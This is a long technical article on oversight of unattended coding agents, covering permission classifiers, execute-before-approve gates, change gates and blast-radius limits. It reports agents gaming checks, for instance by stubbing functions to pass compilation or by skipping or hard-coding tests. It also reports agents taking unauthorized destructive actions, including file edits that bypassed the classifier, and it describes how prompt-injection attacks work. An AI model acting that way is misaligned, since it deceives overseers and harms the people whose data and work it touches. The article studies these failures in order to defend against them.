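Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find out which ones auto mode would allow. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the repository and where data may go. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

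The improvement on unseen attacks is the more valuable result, because Anthropic could have reached a low miss rate on the shared ones just by blocking those cases. Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for the unseen set. If that rate also started at 12%, the reported changes would bring it to about 8%. Neither percentage estimates the miss rate on ordinary work, as Anthropic says, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

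Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the campaign as a pilot meant to develop a method for such tests. Apollo also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its *AI Agent Monitoring* announces that the company is building a monitoring tool for coding agents.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is a limited comparison of the two gates because the attacks rarely succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with all permission checks bypassed. The average success rate was then only 0.09%, which left almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, so Auto-review and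 its sandbox together prevented roughly two-thirds of the successes. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

### The trouble with flagged sessions

Tests on invented attacks don't show how often harm happens in real use. Anthropic addressed this more directly by comparing flagged real sessions, and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto sessions. The rate was lower in auto sessions at every severity level.

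Users chose their own mode, and the comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so the result depends on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If harmless sessions brought the flagged totals to 1,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

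Auto sessions could well attract more harmless flags, since they run longer and contain more actions that might trigger one. Longer sessions also have more opportunities for real harm, which could bias the comparison the other way. Counts of flagged sessions and total sessions in each mode would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic published neither.

### Ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and got much worse results. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The user's aim is always clear, but the exact targets may not be. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". Under a fixed rule based on the ticket, owner and environment, the agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but must leave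 job-dev-4812-s alone.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. A model compared each one with the list of authorized targets, and a human checker agreed with the model's judgment in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

| | Unauthorized actions let through | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
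| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Auto mode performed poorly on both kinds of error, so changing its threshold alone wouldn't have fixed it. It blocked more unauthorized actions in high-impact environments, such as production, than in low-impact ones, but it also blocked more authorized actions (34.8%, compared with 9.2%). Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

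In some tasks, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files or cancelling jobs, it opened the file that recorded them and removed the entries. The classifier didn't check these edits because they were inside the project. The agent was using the tool available to it, not trying to evade the classifier.

### How 17% and 81% can both be right

The skipped edits explain only a small part of the difference. Without them, the miss rate falls from 81% to 70%, which is still four times the 17% that Anthropic measured.

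The tasks account for much of the rest. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorized and unauthorized targets next to each other, often with almost identical names, and call their benchmark a stress test that shouldn't stand in for ordinary use. The classifier works without tool results, so it usually has no way to find out who owns a job. It was slightly better at stopping commands with many targets than commands with a single wrong one, which suggests that it was reacting to the size of an operation more than to the user's authority over it. (Part of that pattern comes from the mix of tasks.)

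The two studies also define a dangerous action differently. AmPermBench counts cancelling a colleague's idle development job as unauthorized, just as it does deleting production data. Anthropic's 52 actions had all been refused or flagged by someone, so they are probably more serious, but they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed. AmPermBench includes mistakes that are easy to miss because the names look plausible, and 17% may be too optimistic for those.

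For the nightly loop, a miss rate of 17% would let a dangerous action through about one night in six, and a rate of 81% about four nights in five. Which figure is closer depends on the work. Updating libraries in one team's repository should resemble Anthropic's sample more. Deleting "stale" resources on a shared cluster looks much like AmPermBench, and an operator who wants that done overnight should list the resources by name.

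Anthropic has changed the classifier's model and rules since the April 2026 test. By default, the classifier now blocks the deletion of a live resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Most edits inside the working directory still skip the classifier. Editing a list of jobs won't cancel the jobs on most real clusters, but an edit to a configuration file that another program reads automatically can take effect at once. A team with such files can keep them outside the working directory or write deny rules for them.

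### Running the command before approving it

The text of a command doesn't always show why it is dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a standard command that runs instructions from a file called a Makefile. The Makefile's cleaning step deletes only the build directory in one project, but deletes the source code and the repository's history in another. A gate that receives only the request and the command has the same input in both cases.

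Auto mode covers part of this problem. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can judge the script because its text is in the agent's tool calls. But the text of a Makefile that was already in the project reaches the agent only as a tool result, and Claude Code removes tool results from the classifier's input.

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a gate that runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper first saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated environment with its own files). It then runs the command there with the network off and records what the command does, but withholds the output from the agent. Ordinary software turns this record into a short report of the files that changed, the connections the command attempted, and any passwords or keys it read. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model allows the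 command, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output, so the command runs only once. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 development tasks in which an agent that simply does what the user seems to want may leak a password, delete data or weaken a security control. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

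| | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode, substitute classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own program | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode results are for a modified version of Anthropic's product. The researchers replaced the classifier's model with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. Anthropic's own classifier model might do better on SABER, where the commands often contain some sign of danger. It would have much more trouble with YoloFS-Ext, because a gate that uses only the text can't distinguish a dangerous task from its harmless twin. A stricter model would block more of both. Caper inside Claude Code used the same two models, so the fall from 62.7% to 6.9% comes from how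 the gate works.

The main advantage of running the command was fewer false blocks. Without the report, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm. When a model predicted the effects by reading the files involved, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. When the report gave the effects observed by running the command, the approver blocked 1.0%. It had been blocking harmless commands because of uncertainty about their effects, and the report removed most of that uncertainty.

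The approver also did slightly better with less context. It let one of the 102 dangerous tasks end in harm when it had only the command and the report, compared with eight when it had the whole conversation. These are small numbers from single runs, but they fit Anthropic's finding that a longer transcript made its classifier worse.

Caper may be less effective in practice. Wu and colleagues revised SABER's scoring rules after finding that they produced false alarms. Under the original rules, Caper's harm rate is still lower than auto mode's, at 9.0% versus 16.0%. On SABER, Caper blocked nearly a quarter of all commands, and the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks, down from 57.4% with no approval. Many of those blocks were presumably correct, since every SABER task contains a trap, but neither benchmark measures how often Caper would interrupt ordinary work. Neither includes an attacker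 who knows about Caper and could write a tool that hides its harmful behavior when it detects a sandbox or delays it for a week.

The extra time is tolerable. A typical approval took 3.2 seconds, and the snapshot and tracing took another half second, which adds roughly an hour to a night of 1,000 actions.

More fundamentally, Caper can restore only what is inside its container. Library updates can still work, because a team can open the network to approved package servers and the downloads stay in the container. But Caper can't try deleting a branch on a shared server and then undo it. With the network off, the command would fail, and the report would show only an attempted connection. The approver would have to judge the deletion from the request and the command, as auto mode does.

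Caper also leaves file edits to the surrounding program. If an edit adds harmful code, Caper can catch it when a later command runs that code. If nothing runs the code during the night, it goes into the morning's pull request without a check from either kind of gate.

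## Accepting finished changes without a human reviewer

The nightly loop leaves 20 pull requests by morning, which would take a person five hours to review. A change gate automatically selects which ones to merge. It has some advantages over an action gate, since it can check the whole diff and run for an hour, and a team can usually undo a merge before releasing the code. However, it can reject a bad change only if one of its checks detects the fault.

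### What each check can detect

Suppose the loop replaces an old date library with a newer one and edits 40 lines across six files. A typical gate runs several checks on the result, usually starting with those that take the least compute.

A type checker compares the kind of value each piece of code expects with the kind it receives. It catches a new library that returns text where the old one returned a number, but not one that returns the wrong number. A security scanner compares the code with known patterns, such as a password in a file or a library version with a published vulnerability. It is much less likely to find a page that fails to check who is logged in, because nothing in the code looks unusual.

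Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, so a passing test suite shows only that the program behaves as expected in the cases someone thought to test. For example, a suite with a test for 29 February will catch a library that mishandles that date, but every test will still pass if the library mishandles the night the clocks change and nobody wrote a test for it.

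A second language model can review the diff and catch faults that no one anticipated. For example, it might flag that an edit described as a library update also removes a permission check. However, its decisions are less predictable than test results, and it can reject good code or accept bad code.

Limits on the size and location of a change reduce the damage from a fault that the other checks miss, but they don't show whether the change is correct. For example, a gate might accept changes of at most 200 lines and send anything that touches payments, deployment settings or the gate's own configuration to a person.

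The agent's own report that it has finished shouldn't count as a check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs of four models on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks according to an external check. The paper also distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from a gate that can stop the change. In a code repository, a team can enforce the gate with branch protection.

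### Review at twice the volume

Teams are already moving review to machines because people can't keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure.

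The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

People were doing more real reviewing than before, although these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. People commented on roughly 65 of those 310, up from 39 of the original 100, but the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

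Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether AI-written code needs more review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their company, although AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. Some teams have stopped having people review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes a rule that the company StrongDM gave its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

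Despite all this, the company's merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It does make a severe drop unlikely, because engineers would presumably have reverted more of the new code if a large share of it had been visibly breaking things.

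The revert rate is much weaker evidence about faults that take time to find. A revert happens only if someone notices the fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. Suppose 4% of changes were faulty at first and engineers reverted a quarter of those, for a revert rate of 1%. If the faulty share doubled to 8% and engineers reverted only an eighth of those, the rate would still be 1%. Nobody measured what share of faults engineers noticed, and that share could easily have fallen as people read less of the code.

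Bug fixes could reveal faults that reverts miss. The researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. It is mildly reassuring that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository within two weeks. The company began approving some changes automatically only late in the study, so those changes had little time to cause problems before the data ended.

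### Passing the tests and being mergeable

A more direct way to assess a change gate is to have a project's maintainers review changes that passed its tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes such a study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a code edit for each problem, and the problem counts as solved if the edit passes the tests.

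METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written edits. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written edits that the projects had already merged, and weren't told who had written each edit. They accepted only 68% of the human-written edits, so some of their rejections reflect taste or changed standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI acceptance rates by 68%. Even then, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI edits that passed the tests.

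Not all of the rejected edits were dangerous. Maintainers rejected some for poor style, some for breaking unrelated code, and some for not fixing the problem. The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors. These errors matter most in an unattended loop because code that passes its tests without fixing the problem may go unnoticed, whereas a team can tidy up awkward code later.

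METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so current models may well do better. The result is still a warning to anyone who relies mainly on tests to accept changes, because every edit the maintainers rejected had already passed the tests.

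OpenAI's audits found faults in the tests. In February 2026, it reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it had examined had tests that reject correct solutions. It had chosen problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark should be lower. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249.

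Only some of these faults would let bad work through a gate. Engineers judged low-coverage tests, which can pass an incomplete fix, to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Overly strict tests instead reject valid solutions over unspecified details. In a loop, such tests waste an overnight run on retries or push the agent towards code that suits the test better than the task.

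OpenAI attributes much of this to how people write tests in ordinary projects. A developer who adds a test along with a change usually wants to confirm that particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. The same is probably true of the tests in a company's own repository.

### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent that keeps working until a check passes may pass it without doing what the check was meant to measure. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an example from a large rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Sumner asked Claude to get all the parts of the new version to compile, and it began replacing functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do the work.

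The agents didn't necessarily intend to deceive anyone, since the request mentioned only compiling and stubbing a function does remove its compiler error. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and says the behaviour stopped within a few hours. He doesn't say how many functions were affected, so the case shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

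Tests are open to the same problem. An agent can hard-code the expected answers for a test's inputs, loosen the expected value, mark the test as skipped, or hide the error that made it fail. Retrying makes these outcomes more likely because the loop discards every failed attempt and keeps the first one that passes, whatever the reason.

The simplest defence is to run tests that the agent can't edit. The gate can fetch the test files from a protected copy instead of the agent's branch, and have a person review any proposed edit to an existing test. The agent can still add tests, but they shouldn't replace the existing ones.

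Protected tests don't stop an agent from writing code that works only for the inputs it has read. Hidden tests can catch this by checking the same behaviour with other inputs, stored where the agent can't read them. They become less useful with repeated attempts, because each result gives the agent some information about what they check. A team can slow this by reporting only whether the whole hidden set passed and by limiting the number of attempts.

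The gate, not the agent, should have permission to merge or push to the main branch. The gate should also attach each result to the exact version it tested. Jarmak recommends treating a corrected attempt as a new candidate with a new identity. Without that rule, an agent could pass with one version of the code, add another edit, and merge both.

### A second model as reviewer

A model reviewer adds little if it misses the same bad changes as the author model's tests, just as the hired testers added little to the action gate. If each missed 30% of bad changes, 9% would get past both with independent misses and 30% with identical ones.

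*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that author and reviewer models from the same family are likely to miss many of the same faults, because they share training data and design. It adds that a reviewer without an outside specification can only compare the code with itself, so it has no basis for detecting a misunderstanding of the task that the author model implemented consistently. The argument is theoretical, and two experiments from 2026 only partly support it.

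In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A reviewer then read each solution and submitted a final version, without running any code. The researchers graded both versions with hidden tests.

| Author | Reviewer | Failing solutions fixed | Working solutions broken | Pass rate before and after |
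|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own failures when it reviewed its own solutions, so review by the same model can be useful. Review by a different model wasn't reliably better. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it broke more than four times as many as it fixed. The reviewer's ability seems to matter more than its independence. A team with access to the stronger model might do better to have it write the code, since Claude alone scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 with Claude's review.

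The ten problems that Claude failed are the most worrying for a change gate, because a gate exists to catch the faults that remain after a strong author has finished. Each reviewer fixed only three of the ten. This is a very small sample, though, and some of those problems may be hard for every model.

A gate that only accepts or rejects wouldn't break working code itself, but its mistakes would block that code, and the code's author might then break it while trying to satisfy the reviewer. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also finds that models over-criticize correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. Rerunning the tests after every revision would catch some of the damage.

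*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the overlap between reviewers more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 samples of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Both models found 41.2% of the errors that at least one of them found.

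That is a useful gain, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair still missed 43% of the errors. Song also found that the study's raw outputs are missing for the same-model reviews, and excluded one run because it was so doubtful.

The result is also limited because Claude didn't make the planted errors itself while writing. They can be used to measure how far two reviewers' misses overlap, but not whether a reviewer shares the author's blind spots. To find that out, a team needs a sample of the author's real mistakes.

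### Tests written by the author

An agent that writes its own tests can also repeat its mistakes in them. Suppose it incorrectly treats 1900 as a leap year, both in a date function and in a test that expects 29 February 1900 to be a valid date. The function passes the test, so the gate accepts both.

The quality of agent-written tests isn't otherwise much of a concern. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) compared tests from a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch with tests from Django and Pandas, two large, mature open-source projects. For each test, Leith undid the code change that came with it and checked whether the test then failed. Claude's tests did so 96.6% of the time, compared with 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for Pandas.

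All three did far worse when Leith introduced small artificial faults into the changed code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Individual tests caught 53.2% of these faults in Claude's project, 48.0% in Django and 45.0% in Pandas. Running the whole suite caught slightly more, about 59% in Claude's project and 58% in a part of Django of similar size. Leith warns that these rates have no absolute meaning, since artificial faults differ from real ones. Still, a passing suite can clearly miss many small errors, whoever wrote it.

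Neither measurement covers the 1900 mistake, because both treat the current code as correct. Undoing a change shows whether the test fails on the old behaviour, and adding an artificial fault shows whether it fails on a slightly different version of the code. Earlier research that Leith cites found that language models often write tests that record what the code does instead of what it should do, though that research used older models than these.

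A team can reduce this risk by having someone write down the expected results before the agent starts. That can be a short list, such as ten dates and whether each is valid, and it takes much less time to check than the code does.

### Estimating the overlap

A team can measure how much its own checks overlap, starting with the agent's first drafts. These contain many more mistakes than the loop's accepted changes, and the agent hasn't yet adjusted them to pass the gate. At one bad change in a thousand, a month's 600 accepted changes would contain fewer than one bad change on average.

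In a hypothetical example, a team collects 400 first drafts and runs both the tests and a model reviewer on every one, without showing the agent either result. People then review all the drafts without seeing those results and judge 60 to be bad.

| Bad drafts | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fail | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Tests pass | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 36 | 24 | 60 |

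The tests miss 20 of the 60 drafts and the reviewer misses 24. If those misses were independent, about eight drafts (one-third of 40% of 60) would get past both. In fact, 16 do, twice as many.

The relevant row is the one for drafts that pass the tests. The reviewer accepts 80% of the bad drafts that the tests miss, compared with 40% of all bad drafts, so adding it to the gate would remove only one in five of the remaining bad changes. The row has just 20 drafts, so the 80% is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 58% to 92%), but the true rate is very unlikely to be as low as 40%.

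At 15 minutes each, reviewing 400 drafts takes 100 hours. A team that already trusts its tests could save time by having people review only the drafts that pass, which is enough to measure what the model reviewer adds. People also miss faults, and METR's maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human-written edits that their projects had accepted, so two people should judge each doubtful case. Any fault that gets past the tests, the model and the people won't appear in the table until it causes trouble. Faults in final changes may also be harder to detect than faults in first drafts, so this estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

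### Why automatic checking worked for Bun

The Bun rewrite is about as favourable a case as automatic checking is likely to get. Bun was 535,496 lines of code in the Zig programming language, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. He ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 Claude agents working at once, and merged the result after 11 days in May 2026. By his estimate, three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model, so he is an interested party. But Willison (2026) checked one of his claims and found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code.

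One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and the failing tests. Sumner merged the code after the full test suite passed on all six platforms and he checked that the tests were really running.

The tests were unusually strong for this task. On Linux alone, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. They existed before the rewrite and were in a third language, TypeScript, so the agents could run them on the Rust version without rewriting them. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. More importantly, the old program already defined the right behaviour, so the agents could look at what the old code did whenever they had a question about what the new code should do.

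People were also more involved than the speed suggests. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation rules with Claude before any coding began. He then monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, read a lot of the code and changed the agents' instructions when the same mistake kept appearing. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 a.m. while the team slept, so some of the work was unattended, but a person still oversaw the decision to merge.

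Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, an agent copied a debugging check that contained necessary code. Zig always ran that code, but Rust removes such checks from release builds, so the feature worked in debug builds and broke for users. In another, an agent left a placeholder of 64, marked as temporary in a comment, where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the limit. Both mistakes got past two reviewing agents, the compiler and more than a million checks.

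Delaying the release after the merge limited the damage. Sumner was confident enough to merge the new version in May but not to release it. By July it was still available only as a preview, although Claude Code had been using it since June. In the meantime, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and set up continuous testing with random inputs.

Gergely says a team that wants to repeat this needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices. Many projects don't have such a test suite. A new feature has no older version to compare it with, so somebody has to decide how it should behave. Somebody also has to decide what is right when people judge quality by eye, as they do with page layout.

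The nightly loop's three jobs also differ in how easily they can be checked automatically. Library updates and the removal of dead code should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so a gate can run the old and new versions on the same recorded inputs and reject any unexpected difference. Repairs to unreliable tests are much harder to check because the agent has to edit part of the gate, and the easiest way to stop a test from failing at random is to make it check less. A person should review those repairs, which would take an hour and a quarter if they made up five of the night's 20 changes.

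## How the scope of permitted actions sets the oversight needed

Every gate that researchers have tested lets some dangerous actions through, and the harm these actions can do depends on what the agent can reach. The nightly loop can ruin a night's work if it runs in a disposable copy of the repository, but if it also has a password for the production database, it can destroy the company's customer records.

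### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage the failure could do. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with its tools, credentials and network access. A gate makes a failure less likely, while an enforced boundary such as a sandbox limits the damage.

Suppose the nightly loop attempts one dangerous action a night, and each one that runs does all the damage it can. Each such action would destroy an hour of work if the loop runs in a disposable container, but would lead to 500 hours of restoring data and dealing with customers if the loop has access to production.

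| Setup | Dangerous actions that run in 30 nights | Damage from each | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production access, gate with a 17% miss rate | 5.1 | 500 hours | 2,550 hours |
| Container, no gate | 30 | 1 hour | 30 hours |
| Container, same gate | 5.1 | 1 hour | 5 hours |

The gate alone would match the container alone only if its miss rate were 0.2% (1 in 500). The lowest miss rate Anthropic has reported on real overeager actions is 6.6%, at a setting that blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. In the container with no gate, even an agent that attempted ten dangerous actions a night would cause a loss of only 300 hours, less than an eighth of the loss from the more reliable agent with production access. It probably wouldn't get much work done, but that would be a usefulness problem rather than a safety problem.

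A boundary also makes the risk easier to estimate. The miss rate of auto mode's gate varies widely between tests, but a team can work out the worst case inside a container by listing its contents.

This advantage depends on the boundary containing the agent's actions. If one dangerous action in a thousand escaped the container and did 500 hours of damage, the expected damage without a gate would rise from 30 hours to 45. If one in a hundred escaped, it would rise to about 180 hours, most of it from the escapes.

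Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the blast radius, or the damage a failure could do, keeps growing as agents become more capable and get more access. In May 2026, it said that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access was now routine. It also decided that the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too high for release in April 2026.

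### What decides the damage

Six properties of an action largely determine how bad it can be.

- Reversibility: whether someone can undo the action completely. A backup helps only if the agent can't destroy it too. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the original data and the recovery data were both within reach.
- Reach: whether the effects stay inside the agent's workspace or extend to shared servers, other companies or the public internet.
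- Secrets: whether the agent can read passwords, access tokens or private data.
- Untrusted content: whether the agent reads text that strangers can write. An honest mistake usually does less than the maximum damage, but an attacker who controls the agent will look for the worst action available.
- Other people: whether the action affects people who didn't start the loop. They haven't accepted the risk, and they may not know what happened or whom to ask for help.
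- The agent's own checks: whether the action can alter the tests, gates, permissions or logs that restrain later actions. One small edit of this kind can increase the damage from everything that follows.

The table below applies these properties to actions the nightly loop might take. The last column gives the least oversight that would be reasonable, which is a judgment and not a measured threshold. These judgments assume commands run in a disposable container with no secrets and only the network access each action requires.

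| Action | What decides the damage | Least oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the repository | Changes nothing, but the file may contain a secret or planted instructions | No review, provided the team keeps secrets out of the repository |
| Edit code in a disposable copy | Version control can undo it | No review until the change gate |
| Run tests with the network off | Can run any code, but only inside the container | No review of each run |
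| Install a library from an approved server | Brings in code and text from strangers | Automatic check of the name and version |
| Open any web page | Exposes the agent to strangers' text, and a request can carry data out | No review if the session has no private data, otherwise a fixed list of sites |
| Push to a new branch on the shared server | Colleagues can see it, and it may start other programs | Action gate, with a credential that works only for the loop's own branches |
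| Merge a change into the main branch | Affects colleagues, but a team can usually undo it before release | Change gate outside the agent's control, and a person for sensitive files |
| Delete a shared branch or cancel a job | May destroy someone else's work | A person lists the exact targets in advance |
| Send an email or comment on an outside project | Affects strangers, and nobody can make them forget it | A person approves the text and the recipient |
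| Edit the tests, gates or permissions that restrain the agent | Weakens every later check | A person approves it, and the agent can't write to the files directly |
| Change or delete production data | Affects customers, and recovery may be incomplete | A person approves it after someone has tested a separate backup |
| Deploy to production | Affects every user at once | A person approves it, unless the release is gradual and an automatic rollback restores everything |

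A gradual release to production can be easier to undo than an email, even though it sounds more serious. A new version of a web page might go to 1% of users and be withdrawn within minutes, whereas an email to a customer can't be unsent. This doesn't apply to a release that also changes stored data, because restoring the old code won't restore the data.

The environment can also move an action from one row to another. Pushing a branch is fairly harmless if the shared server only stores it, but it is much closer to a deployment if the server automatically runs every new branch with production passwords available. The action gate can't distinguish these cases by the command alone, so someone has to find out what the server does with new branches and restrict it before the loop starts.

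### Permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose the nightly loop can read release notes on the web, open the company's private source code and send data to outside servers. Each permission is ordinary on its own, but together they may let an attacker obtain the source code by planting instructions in the release notes for the agent to follow.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is meant to prevent such combinations. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a single session:

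- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent that needs all three shouldn't operate autonomously and needs human approval or some other reliable validation. In one of Meta's examples, a research assistant browses the open web and fills in forms (A and C), so it uses a browser with no saved sessions and has little access to private information. In another, a coding agent changes internal production systems (B and C), so it receives only data whose authors the company can identify and trust.

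The nightly loop could follow the rule by splitting its work into two sessions. The first would read release notes on the web without access to the private code, and the second would update that code with no outside network access. The first session shouldn't pass on its notes as free text, because they could carry planted instructions. Ordinary software could instead pass on a few fields in a strict format, such as the library's name and version number. Anthropic warns of a similar problem when one agent summarizes untrusted material for another. If the system trusts the summary more than the original page, it also trusts any attack that survived the summarizing.

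Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles. The rule addresses prompt injection but not the agent's own mistakes, so the internal coding agent could satisfy it and still delete a production database. An agent without access to private data can also harm outsiders. One of the main risks Willison lists for running an agent without approvals is that the user's machine could be used to attack other targets.

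Human approval, the rule's fallback, is also a weak safeguard. In Anthropic's experiment, hired testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that the rule is hard to apply to background processes, where human approval may be disruptive or ineffective. Removing one of the three properties is the better choice for an unattended loop.

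### What the agent can do and what it may do

An agent's permitted scope is everything it is technically able to do, while its instructed scope is what someone has said it may do. For example, an operator might tell the nightly loop to delete only the branches it created (its instructed scope) but give it a credential that can delete any branch (its permitted scope).

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there. Security teams already face this gap with ordinary software. The damage an agent could do depends on the actions it is permitted to take, and as Jarmak notes, a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce that potential damage. The warning can make a dangerous action less likely, but only to the extent that the model follows it.

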